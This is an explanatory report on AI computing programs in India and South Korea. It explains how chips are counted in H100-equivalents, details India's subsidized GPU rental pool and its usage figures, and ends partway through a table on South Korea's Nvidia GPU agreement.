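# AI compute buildouts in India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

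## How a country's AI computing power is counted

India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have a program to get more of the chips that train and run AI models. India subsidizes the rental of privately owned chips. South Korea buys chips with public money and has a supply agreement with Nvidia, the American company that is the largest designer of AI chips. Japan combines state supercomputers with subsidies to companies that build their own. Taiwan has a public computing center, and Taiwanese server manufacturers have built large installations beside it. A common aim of such programs is "sovereign AI", meaning AI models and computing power under national control.

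Governments and companies usually announce these programs as a number of chips. These numbers are hard to compare because some refer to chips not yet manufactured, and a chip from 2026 can do almost nine times as many calculations per second as one from 2022.

### GPUs, clusters and pools

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and both training and running it require enormous amounts of multiplication and addition. A GPU does many of these calculations in parallel. In training, a developer sets the model's numbers by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question. The research group Epoch AI tracks the supply of these chips. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the release price of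 one common GPU, the H100, at $34,000. The most advanced AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Many GPUs share the work of training a large model. Each GPU processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and the GPUs must repeatedly exchange results. If the exchange is slow, they wait. *Chip Specifications*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's bandwidth as 450 gigabytes per second between chips in the same eight-chip server, and 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second from each chip to other servers.

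In an invented example, every GPU must send 10 gigabytes before the next step can start. This takes about 0.02 seconds inside a server and 0.2 seconds between servers. If the GPUs are split between two cities and share one line, so that each gets a hundredth of the server-to-server speed, the exchange takes 20 seconds and the chips may be idle for most of the training run.

A GPU cluster can run larger training jobs than a GPU pool of the same size. A cluster is a set of GPUs at one site, wired together so that they can work on one job. A pool is a set of GPUs that one program offers but that belong to several owners at several sites. If a pool of 10,000 GPUs consists of ten groups of 1,000, the largest ordinary training job it can run uses 1,000 GPUs. The difference is much smaller for inference, because one server or a few can often hold the whole model and separate sites can serve different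 users. A pool also suits many research teams that each want to train a small model.

GPUs in different data centers can work together. Nvidia sells networking equipment for this, and engineers can arrange for distant sites to exchange results less often. But someone has to buy and install the equipment, and listing many owners' GPUs on one website does not connect them.

Cluster size can affect a national count of AI computing power. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that chips Chinese companies use remotely make up roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power, but a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because the rented chips are in much larger clusters than the chips China makes itself.

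### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different generations requires a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent, often shortened to H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it by peak speed on paper:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and as a rough rule halving the length doubles the speed. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major AI companies also use them for training. It uses the H100 as the reference because this was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

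Nvidia's chips come in generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, the B200 and B300 to Blackwell, and Rubin is the newest. Dividing the published speeds by the H100's gives these conversion factors:

| Chip | Generation | First shipped | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory in an eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
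| H100 | Hopper | late 2022 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 640 GB |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 1.1 TB |
| B200 | Blackwell | late 2024 | 4,500 (about 5,000 in racks) | 2.3 (2.5 in racks) | 1.4 TB |
| B300 | Blackwell | mid-2025 | 4,500 (5,000 in racks) | 2.3 (2.5 in racks) | 2.1 TB |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 2.3 TB |

The H100 speed is from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Nvidia rates eight H200s the same as eight H100s. It also supplies the speeds for the Blackwell and Rubin servers, but marks the Rubin values as preliminary. Blackwell has two factors because Nvidia sells it both in servers with eight GPUs and in racks of 72, called GB200 and GB300. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the rating per GPU 10% higher in the racks, and the 5,000 for the B300 comes from specifications Lockwood compiled. If an announcement does not mention racks, the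 lower factor is the cautious choice.

It is easy to get these factors wrong by two times or more. Nvidia often quotes a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the model contains zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Nvidia says this doubles performance. The "dense" speed makes no such assumption. *H100*, a specification sheet from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, lists 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity and half that without. Nvidia's current server page gives sparse 8-bit speeds for Blackwell and dense ones for Rubin. Eight Rubins, listed at 140 quadrillion operations per second, therefore look about twice as fast as eight B200s, listed at 72, when they are nearly four times as fast.

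The same page lists two kinds of 8-bit speed, one for floating-point numbers (FP8) and one for integers (INT8). The two are equal on the Hopper chips and the B200. Nvidia cut the integer speed sharply on the B300 and has kept it low on Rubin, at 250 trillion operations per second. A Rubin would count as about an eighth of an H100 if measured by integer speed. The table uses floating-point speeds throughout.

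Even the number of GPUs can be ambiguous. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped. As You and colleagues explain, this meant three million in the ordinary sense, because each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon and Huang had counted the pieces. An announcement using Huang's method would overstate a country's holdings twofold.

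### What the measure leaves out

Epoch AI itself calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. It is based on the peak performance listed on a chip's specification sheet, and real jobs run below that peak by amounts that depend on the rest of the system.

Memory is the most obvious omission. The H200 and H100 count the same, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A model with 700 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits in a server of eight H200s but not in one of eight H100s. How fast a chip can read its memory also matters, especially for inference. The clearest example is the H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only about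 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20's memory is very fast, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model.

The measure also leaves out networking, so a cluster and a scattered pool of the same chips get the same score. It leaves out software as well. SemiAnalysis credits the H100 with the deepest software support of any AI chip. A rival chip with the same rating may be worth less to a user who would first have to rewrite programs for it.

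These omissions affect growth rates as well as levels. Epoch AI's newer index for inference includes memory and the links between chips. Its overview *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The choice of 8-bit numbers also matters more than it used to. Epoch AI argues that another number length would usually give similar ratios between chips, which is true for Hopper and Blackwell but not for Rubin. Nvidia rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 at 989 trillion, a ratio of 4.0, compared with 8.8 at 8 bits. Noetra, a Japanese company, plans 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which equal about 242,000 H100s at 8 bits but about 110,000 at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is the standard, and one chip is not a good reason to abandon it, but totals that include many Rubins deserve some caution.

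### Pledged, delivered, in service

A count also has to specify whether it covers pledged chips, delivered chips or chips in service. Pledged chips are those a government or company has announced or contracted for. Delivered chips have physically arrived, and chips in service are installed and open to users.

A hypothetical example shows how large the differences between counts can be. A government announces 50,000 GPUs by 2030, with 10,000 B200s first and 40,000 Rubins later. After two years, the B200s have arrived, but 3,000 are in storage because their building has no grid connection.

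| Stage | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | 50,000 | 375,000 |
| Delivered | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| In service | 7,000 | 16,000 |

The 7,000 working GPUs are 14% of the number pledged, which is the figure a press release is likely to use. They provide about 4% of the pledged computing power, because the fastest chips are not yet in service. If the working GPUs are split among three sites, with 4,000 at the largest, the biggest cluster a developer in this country can use for a training run has 4,000 GPUs.

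The wait for electricity in the example is realistic. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so the 3,000 stored GPUs would need about 6 megawatts.

Published statistics handle the stages differently. Epoch AI's sales figures are meant to cover chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running, so they correspond to the middle row of the table. They also do not subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while most chips are only a few years old. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on clusters and has a separate chart for planned clusters through 2030. It adds plans with no date to the 2030 total if they are smaller than the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s. This is a reasonable convention for a chart, but it treats plans with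 no deadline as if they were due by 2030.

Pledged chips can also be counted twice, because a government and a company may each announce the same ones. A pledge usually covers chips to be added over several years, whereas a country's stock is the chips in service on a given date. Comparing one country's pledge for 2030 with another's stock in 2026 therefore shows very little about which is ahead.

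India's program has its own term, "onboarded," for a GPU that a private provider has offered through the government's portal, whether or not it is in use.

### Location and ownership

The remaining choice is which country a chip belongs to. One can count chips by where they stand or by who owns them.

Suppose a large American cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, builds a data center in India with 10,000 GPUs. A count by location adds 10,000 GPUs to India's total. A count by ownership adds them to the United States' total instead. If a Japanese startup rents all of them over the internet, a count by use adds them to Japan's total.

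Epoch AI maintains data on where AI chips are located, who owns them and who uses them. Its location data combine customs records with domestic production figures, as *Geopolitics of AI* describes. According to its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which covers ownership, most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of use. The ownership data are of limited help for the four countries here because they have no separate entries for Indian or Korean owners. They cover the largest US cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

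Neither location nor ownership fully reflects what a government means by sovereign AI. Chips on a country's soil fall under its laws and use its electricity, but a foreign owner may decide who can rent them and at what price. Chips that a national company owns abroad are subject to another state's rules. Location is easier to check than ownership, since a data center is a visible building with a power connection, while ownership can run through subsidiaries and leases. The country figures in the following sections are therefore by location unless otherwise stated.

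Taiwan's factories assemble AI servers for customers all over the world, so many GPUs enter the island and then leave inside finished servers. A count by location should include only the GPUs that stay.

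## India: private GPUs rented out at subsidized prices

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI program, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million), or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Of this, ₹4,564 crore, or 44%, is for computing, according to Entrepreneur India's *1,000 GPUs To Be Procured Under IndiaAI Mission*. The rest is for datasets, Indian AI models, training courses, startup finance, safety research and similar work.

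Private companies buy the GPUs, install them in their own data centers and offer them for rent through a government website. A tender sets the rental price, and the government uses its computing money to pay part of the rent for users it has approved.

### How the tender sets prices

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the mission, invited companies in August 2024 to apply for "empanelment," a place on a list of approved suppliers. More than 50 companies came to a preliminary meeting, according to Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. Only Indian companies could bid, alone or in groups of up to three. They had to run the service from data centers in India and keep users' data in the country. Successful bidders had six months to install at least 1,000 AI chips, according to Entrepreneur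 India's *Government Advances IndiaAI Mission with INR 10,000 Crore GPU Procurement Tender*.

Nineteen companies bid. The ministry invited 13 of them to present their plans, found ten technically qualified and opened their price offers on January 22, 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ten included Tata Communications, the data center company Yotta, and Jio Platforms, part of the conglomerate Reliance.

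Each company quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it wanted to offer. The lowest bidder for each type joined the list first, and other companies could offer that chip only if they matched the lowest quote, which Indian officials call the L1 price. For example, the cloud company E2E Networks set the L1 price for the usual server version of the H100 by bidding ₹170 an hour.

A place on the list lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12. New companies can apply every quarter but must bid at or below the existing L1 price, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The table shows hourly L1 rental prices per chip, before any subsidy. The May prices are from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

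| Chip | Market price, according to MeitY | Lowest bid, January 2025 | Lowest bid, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | no bid | no bid | ₹323 |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM) | ₹645 | ₹140 | ₹140 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | ₹480 | ₹170 | ₹153 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹378 | ₹210 | ₹168 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹110 | ₹64 | ₹58 |
| Nvidia L4 | ₹221 | ₹50 | ₹45 |

The H200 costs less than the H100, although it has the same speed and more memory, because a different company made the lowest bid for each. Prices from the second round also seem to reflect companies' costs less than one might expect. Cyfuture, which set the new prices for the H100, the MI300X and the Gaudi 2, knew the prices it had to beat. It bid exactly 10% below the old price for the H100 and the Gaudi 2, and exactly 20% below for the MI300X.

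The official discounts may be overstated. MeitY reports an 88% discount on a server with eight H100s, but it compares the bid with a market price of ₹11,208 an hour, while eight single H100s would cost ₹3,840 an hour at the ministry's own market price. The average discount of 42% that the ministry reported to parliament in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) is probably a better guide, though it too depends on published list prices, and large customers often pay less.

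### How a user applies

The IndiaAI Compute Portal is open to researchers, students, startups, small businesses and government bodies. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* gives the conditions. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently influential journal. A startup needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. IndiaAI describes the procedure:

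1. The user logs in with a government digital identity and uploads proof of eligibility, which an official checks.
2. The user submits a project proposal, with a technical plan, the expected benefits and an estimated bill.
3. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. (One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour.) A government committee decides on larger requests.
4. The user has to start within 30 days, or the approval expires.
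5. The provider bills the user for the part that the subsidy does not cover.

The automatic limit equals eight GPUs running for 26 days. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one from scratch. The committee accepts larger requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A startup that misses the January 25 deadline by a day gets its answer on March 10 instead of February 10.

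### One user's bill

Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 per GPU-hour. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, says this is about a third of the global cost, according to Forbes India's *India to add 20,000 GPUs, AI investments may cross $200 billion* (2026). That implies a market price of about ₹195. The ₹65 is an average across very different chips. MeitY put the average L1 price at ₹115.85 in early 2025, so a user paying 60% of that would pay about ₹70.

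Suppose a startup needs 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly three eight-GPU servers running for a week. The table shows its bill if it rents average GPUs or H100s and the state pays 40%.

| | Average GPU, per hour | Average GPU, total | H100, per hour | H100, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | ₹195 | ₹780,000 | ₹480 | ₹1,920,000 |
| Provider's price | ₹108 | ₹433,000 | ₹153 | ₹612,000 |
| State pays | ₹43 | ₹173,000 | ₹61 | ₹245,000 |
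| Startup pays | ₹65 | ₹260,000 | ₹92 | ₹367,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the tender. The startup saves ₹520,000 with the average GPU, and two-thirds of this comes from the provider's low price. With the H100, the share is more than four-fifths, if the ministry's market price is right. The scheme is therefore cheap for the government, but it depends on companies being willing to rent out GPUs well below the usual price.

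The government first planned to pay up to 50% of the cost, then settled on up to 40% in January 2025. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* later reported that startups building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) would get the whole cost back. But its figures for the largest such project, by the Bengaluru startup Sarvam, still show a 40% subsidy. Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore. The bill is very close to the price of 4,096 H100s for six months at ₹139 an hour each, the first round's rate for a six-month reservation. The mission can also give model developers grants or buy shares in them, which may cover some of the remaining 60%.

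By May 2026 the government had allocated ₹1,326 crore in subsidies, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. This is 29% of the computing budget, a little over two years into a five-year program.

### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

The original target was 10,000 GPUs. The ten qualified bidders in the first round offered 18,693, and MeitY told parliament in February 2025 that 14,461 of these were already installed. The companies therefore had more than three-quarters of the first pool before the government paid any rent. Some may have bought GPUs hoping to be selected, but much of the early growth came from listing existing GPUs in one place.

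Some bidders did not accept the L1 prices at first. Bidders offered 14,517 GPUs at those prices in March 2025 and 18,417 by May. A second round with seven successful bidders added 15,916, for a total of 34,333. A third round added 3,850, according to StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure*, bringing the total to 38,183. The government told parliament in March 2026 that the total was 38,231, according to Andhra Vilas' *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 AI Projects* (2026).

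The chip mix is clearest for the first round, which included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, together 77% of the total, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The other 4,317 included AMD chips, and bidders also quoted prices for Intel, Amazon and smaller Nvidia chips. The second round added the B200, but the government's announcement gives prices for each type without quantities. The third round included 1,050 Trillium chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Trillium chips are Google's own AI processors, not GPUs.

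The mission wants a variety of chips to avoid depending on a single technology, says S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, according to The Hans India's *Param Shakti's supercomputing facility launched at IIT Madras*. This variety makes the total harder to interpret, because an L4, a small chip mainly for inference, counts as one GPU, the same as a B200, which rents for seven times as much.

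The pool is also much larger than any cluster within it. The largest single allocation at the time of Outlook Business' report was Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, about 11% of the 38,231 total.

### Onboarded, installed and in use

Ten days after Vaishnaw gave the total as more than 38,000, he said that the government had "already allocated 34,000" GPUs, according to Forbes India's *AI is a once-in-a-generation transition* (2026). The second figure is probably the old total of 34,333, from before the third round, rather than the number in use. When the government first announced that total in May 2025, it was counting GPUs that companies had offered, many of which were not yet installed.

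| Date | Number | What it counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | government target | pledged |
| January 2025 | 18,693 | offers from ten qualified bidders | pledged, partly delivered |
| February 2025 | 14,461 | GPUs installed at bidders' sites | delivered |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | total after two rounds | onboarded |
| June 2025 | about 17,000 | GPUs installed | delivered |
| December 2025 | nearly 25,000 | GPUs in operation | in service |
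| February 2026 | 15,114 | GPUs that portal users were using | in service and in use |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | total after three rounds | onboarded |

The June 2025 figure is from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025). StartupTalky reported that two first-round bidders, Jio and CtrlS, had not started installing their GPUs by then. Officials gave Aryan the December figure. The February figure is from *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research group.

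The best estimate for the number of GPUs in service is therefore about 25,000, roughly two-thirds of the official total. That estimate is a year old, and the number may now be higher because providers still had about 13,000 GPUs to install. The officials also said all 25,000 were in use, which is hard to reconcile with Takshashila's figure of 15,114 two months later. The officials may have included GPUs that providers were renting to their own customers outside the portal.

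### The target of 100,000

In February 2026 Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, said that India should have roughly 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year, up from 38,000, according to The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026). Other official figures from the same weeks were lower. Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs, which would bring the total to 58,000, and in January an official had told Aryan to expect just over 50,000. Vaishnaw also said that India would eventually need 200,000 or more.

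The subsidized pool will almost certainly miss the target. In August 2026 it still had just over 38,000 GPUs, about the same as in December 2025. Nine companies had passed the technical stage of a fourth round, and Yotta alone proposed 17,000 B300s, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. But by October officials were describing the latest round as one for 10,000 GPUs. Even if all 10,000 were installed by the end of December, the pool would have about 48,000.

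The target may have been meant to include GPUs outside the pool, since Abhishek Singh spoke of GPUs installed in India in general. Private plans are large enough to meet it. Yotta intends to order 95,000 Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). But Yotta had not yet placed the order in late August 2026, so that many chips are very unlikely to be in service by December.

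### Selling the capacity abroad

Growth has been slow partly because providers have struggled to rent out the GPUs they already have. In October 2026 officials said the government would probably encourage them to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A senior official said there was not enough demand in India. The companies had asked for permission to sell abroad, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, which are higher than the L1 price.

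This shows that the state has only limited control over the pool. It decides who gets a subsidy and what those users pay, and it seems to have had some say over other sales, since companies asked for permission. But it does not own the GPUs, and in the first three rounds it apparently did not guarantee that they would be rented. Companies that won a place had to offer very low prices and still bore the cost if nobody rented their chips, so the government can hardly insist that the chips stand idle until an Indian startup needs them.

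The official count of "onboarded" GPUs may also include some that Indian users can't rent. If a provider leases 1,000 GPUs in India to a foreign company for two years, those GPUs may stay in the count.

The government has changed the terms of the new round to give providers more certainty. It plans to buy five years of time on the 10,000 GPUs and pass it on to users as they apply. Business Standard does not give a cost. If the government buys every hour, it will need 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹5,000 crore at the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour. That is more than the mission's entire computing budget, and the newest chips would cost more. The yearly cost would be about ₹1,000 crore, and *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) puts the whole mission's allocation for the coming year at about the same amount.

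Users' payments would cover part of this. The government's net cost over five years would fall to about ₹2,000 crore if users rented every hour and paid 60% of the price, or to about ₹3,500 crore if half the hours went unused. Unless the mission gets more money, the government will have to buy fewer hours than the officials' description suggests. Either way, much of the risk of idle GPUs would move from the companies to the state.

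### Hardware the state owns

India also has state-owned AI hardware, but much less of it. The National Informatics Centre, which runs the government's computer systems, is adding GPUs to its own cloud service, MeghRaj. Abhishek Singh told The Indian Express that some government AI work has to stay on government-owned machines. This is a stricter standard for sovereign AI than the pool's, which requires only that the companies and data centers be Indian.

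In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had issued a purchase order for an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations per second) at the centre's site in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The description doesn't specify the numerical precision, so the system equals about 560 H100s if the figure refers to dense 8-bit operations, or about 1,100 if it refers to 16-bit operations. Either way, it would be only a few percent of the pool, and in August it was still at the pledged stage.

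The older state program is the National Supercomputing Mission, which began in 2015 with about ₹4,500 crore. Mehta (2026), in *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research*, reports that two government departments lead it and that the state research center C-DAC and the Indian Institute of Science carry it out. By September 2026 the mission had installed 40 supercomputers with a combined speed of 68 petaflops (68 million billion operations per second). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.1 exaflops, because supercomputer speeds normally refer to calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI models don't.

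GPU counts are a better basis for comparison. In early 2025 the supercomputing mission had 1,132 GPUs at various stages of installation, including 640 at one site in Bengaluru and 400 at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, according to MeitY. Two older state systems for AI, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi, had another 656 A100s, the generation before the H100. The total of about 1,800 is equivalent to less than 5% of the subsidized pool.

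The supercomputing mission does more than the pool to build Indian hardware. Its newer machines use an Indian server design named Rudra, and 6,000 of these servers were in operation by September 2026, according to Financial Express' *How India is building a supercomputer network to beat foreign supply bottlenecks* (2026). Researchers also seem to want the machines, since a modest 3.1-petaflop system at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras has reached more than 80% utilization, according to The Hans India. But its users are mostly scientists who run simulations, so its utilization is weak evidence of demand for AI chips.

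### Data or GPUs

Sahdev, a physicist and columnist, thinks India is subsidizing the wrong thing. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and a GPU is worth little after about eight years, while data in Indian languages is becoming harder to collect. Machine-written text is filling the web, the last speakers of some languages are dying, and privacy rules are making collection more expensive. Sahdev would keep the GPU subsidy but spend any additional money on recording speech and digitizing archives. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, makes a similar point about the shortage of Indian-language data in an interview with Akshita Singh, in *India's AI compute race*.

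The argument about data is strong, since nobody can record a language after its last speaker has died. The argument about GPUs is weaker, because Sahdev writes as if India were buying chips that will lose their value. In the first three rounds, providers bore that loss, and quarterly bids let the government benefit from falling prices. Sahdev's objection applies much better to the new plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance.

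It is also unclear whether GPU spending has taken money away from data. Sahdev notes that the mission used only about ₹800 crore of its ₹2,000 crore budget last year. The government could have spent far more on data without cutting the GPU subsidy. This year's budget is half as large, so the two are more likely to compete for money, and Sahdev expects the largest item to take priority.

### A few strong teams or many users

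A second dispute concerns who should get the GPUs. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY India would give them to a few deserving players, because the benefits of scale are large in advanced AI. Subbarao prefers a tiered system. Researchers in fields such as AI safety and Indian languages would get a basic amount with little paperwork, and startups with products of public value would get an initial amount and more if they showed results. He worries that a first-come-first-served system would favor institutions good at writing proposals.

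The government argues for broad access by saying that AI computing should not belong only to large corporations. Most users do not need a large cluster. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, told Singh that more than 60% of the startups asking for GPUs want them for inference, and only a small group trains large models for long periods. Kate estimates that training still uses about 80% of GPU-hours.

The scheme has supported a wide range of users, but one company, Sarvam, received most of the early subsidy money. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were from government bodies, 76 from startups and small businesses, 31 from researchers and 5 from students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam's subsidy was ₹99 crore when Outlook Business put total subsidy payments at about ₹112 crore, though the two figures may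 not cover exactly the same payments.

Balaji's argument would be stronger if the pool were full. With thousands of GPUs free, the government can support a few large projects without turning small ones away. A strong team is more likely to be limited by the size of the largest cluster, which dividing the pool differently would not change. The best chips may be an exception, since they could be scarce even when others are idle. Subbarao says that a large part of the pool suits inference better than advanced training. That does not fit the first round, which was mainly H100s and H200s, but it could be true of the later rounds.

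Both sides also assume that users can rely on the GPUs they get. Kate says a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model, since the job may not finish in time. The limit cannot apply to everyone, because Sarvam's bill covers about six months. Subbarao mentions past failures of AIRAWAT and says India has not yet worked out how to run such systems reliably.

Takshashila Institution proposes widening access with vouchers instead, which users could spend at any cloud company that meets common technical standards, including Amazon. It suspects that paperwork is one reason for the low use of the portal. Vouchers would spare users the wait for the committee's monthly decision, but users would have to publish their models and datasets in return. They could also lose the tender's low prices, which are worth more to them than the subsidy. If an H100 rents for ₹480 an hour, a voucher covering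 40% would leave the user paying ₹288, compared with ₹92 on the portal.

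## South Korea: the 260,000-GPU agreement with Nvidia

On October 31, 2025, Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and four of the country's large companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Jensen Huang presented the plan in Gyeongju during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. According to *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to power national AI expansion* (Lee, 2025), Nvidia had never pledged so many chips to a single country. The rollout runs to 2030.

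In South Korea's public program, unlike India's, the state buys the chips. It places them in companies' data centers and lends most of them out for little or no money. The government's share is about a fifth of the 260,000 GPUs. The companies are supposed to buy the rest, and they have published much less about their plans than the government has.

### What the agreement promises

The table shows how the chips are divided, according to Nvidia's announcement (2025). An "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center that trains and runs AI models, and a "digital twin" is a detailed computer simulation of a real factory or machine.

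| Buyer | GPUs | Nvidia's wording | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | "up to 50,000" and "over 50,000" | models and applications by researchers, startups and AI companies |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 | "over 50,000" | chip manufacturing, digital twins, home robots |
| SK Group | 50,000 | a site that "can host over 50,000" | chip manufacturing, cloud service for manufacturers |
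| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | "50,000 Blackwell GPUs" | self-driving cars, smart factories, robots |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | "plans to deploy over 60,000" | Korean AI models, models for industries such as shipbuilding |

Nvidia gives some of these numbers as minimums in one place and maximums in another. *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* (Martin), its blog post about the same event, lists "up to" 50,000 GPUs for Samsung and a site for up to 60,000 for SK. SK's number is the vaguest, since a building that can host 50,000 GPUs may hold far fewer.

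Nvidia did not disclose a delivery schedule or the size of the investment, according to Lee, or the financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025). Naver's part rests on a memorandum of understanding, according to Jo (2025), in *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push*. Such a document normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell. A month after the announcement, the government set up a working group with Samsung, Hyundai, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud to decide how to deliver and use the chips, according to Kwen (2025), in *First batch of Nvidia GPUs arrive in Korea*. There was apparently no detailed schedule before then.

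The agreement is therefore best understood as a promise by Nvidia to supply chips and statements by five buyers that they intend to buy them. It doesn't oblige any Korean company to place an order, but Nvidia's promise has some value because buyers of these chips often wait months for delivery. In June 2026, Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said after meeting Huang that Korea would get top priority, including for orders beyond the 260,000, according to *한국, 엔비디아 AI 가속기 '베라 루빈' 최우선 공급받는다* (조, 2026). Nvidia reaffirmed its pledge in November, when Huang resigned as chief executive, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia will keep GPU pledges after Huang's resignation*.

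The cost is uncertain too. *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* (Jo, 2025) puts the deal at up to $10 billion and the price of one GPU at up to $70,000. At that price, 260,000 GPUs would cost about $18 billion. A $10 billion total implies an average of about $38,000 per GPU, which would make more sense if many of the chips were cheaper models.

SK Telecom, SK's mobile phone company, plans to use Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, and Naver's 60,000 GPUs also include this chip. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia designed it for graphics and simulation as well as AI, and it has roughly a fifth of the B200's 8-bit speed. Neither Nvidia nor the two companies have said how many of their GPUs will be RTX PRO 6000s. If all 260,000 GPUs in the agreement were B200s, the total would be about 590,000 H100-equivalents. If all 110,000 of SK's and Naver's GPUs were RTX PRO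 6000s and the rest were B200s, it would be about 390,000. Purchases of Rubin chips would raise the total.

### The first 13,000 GPUs

The government had already ordered part of its share when Nvidia announced the agreement. In May 2025 it planned to buy 10,000 GPUs, and a supplementary budget that month provided ₩1.46 trillion (about $1 billion). In July the science ministry chose three cloud companies, NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao, to house the chips. The breakdown below follows *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

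| Company | Chip | GPUs | For the state's users | For the company's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
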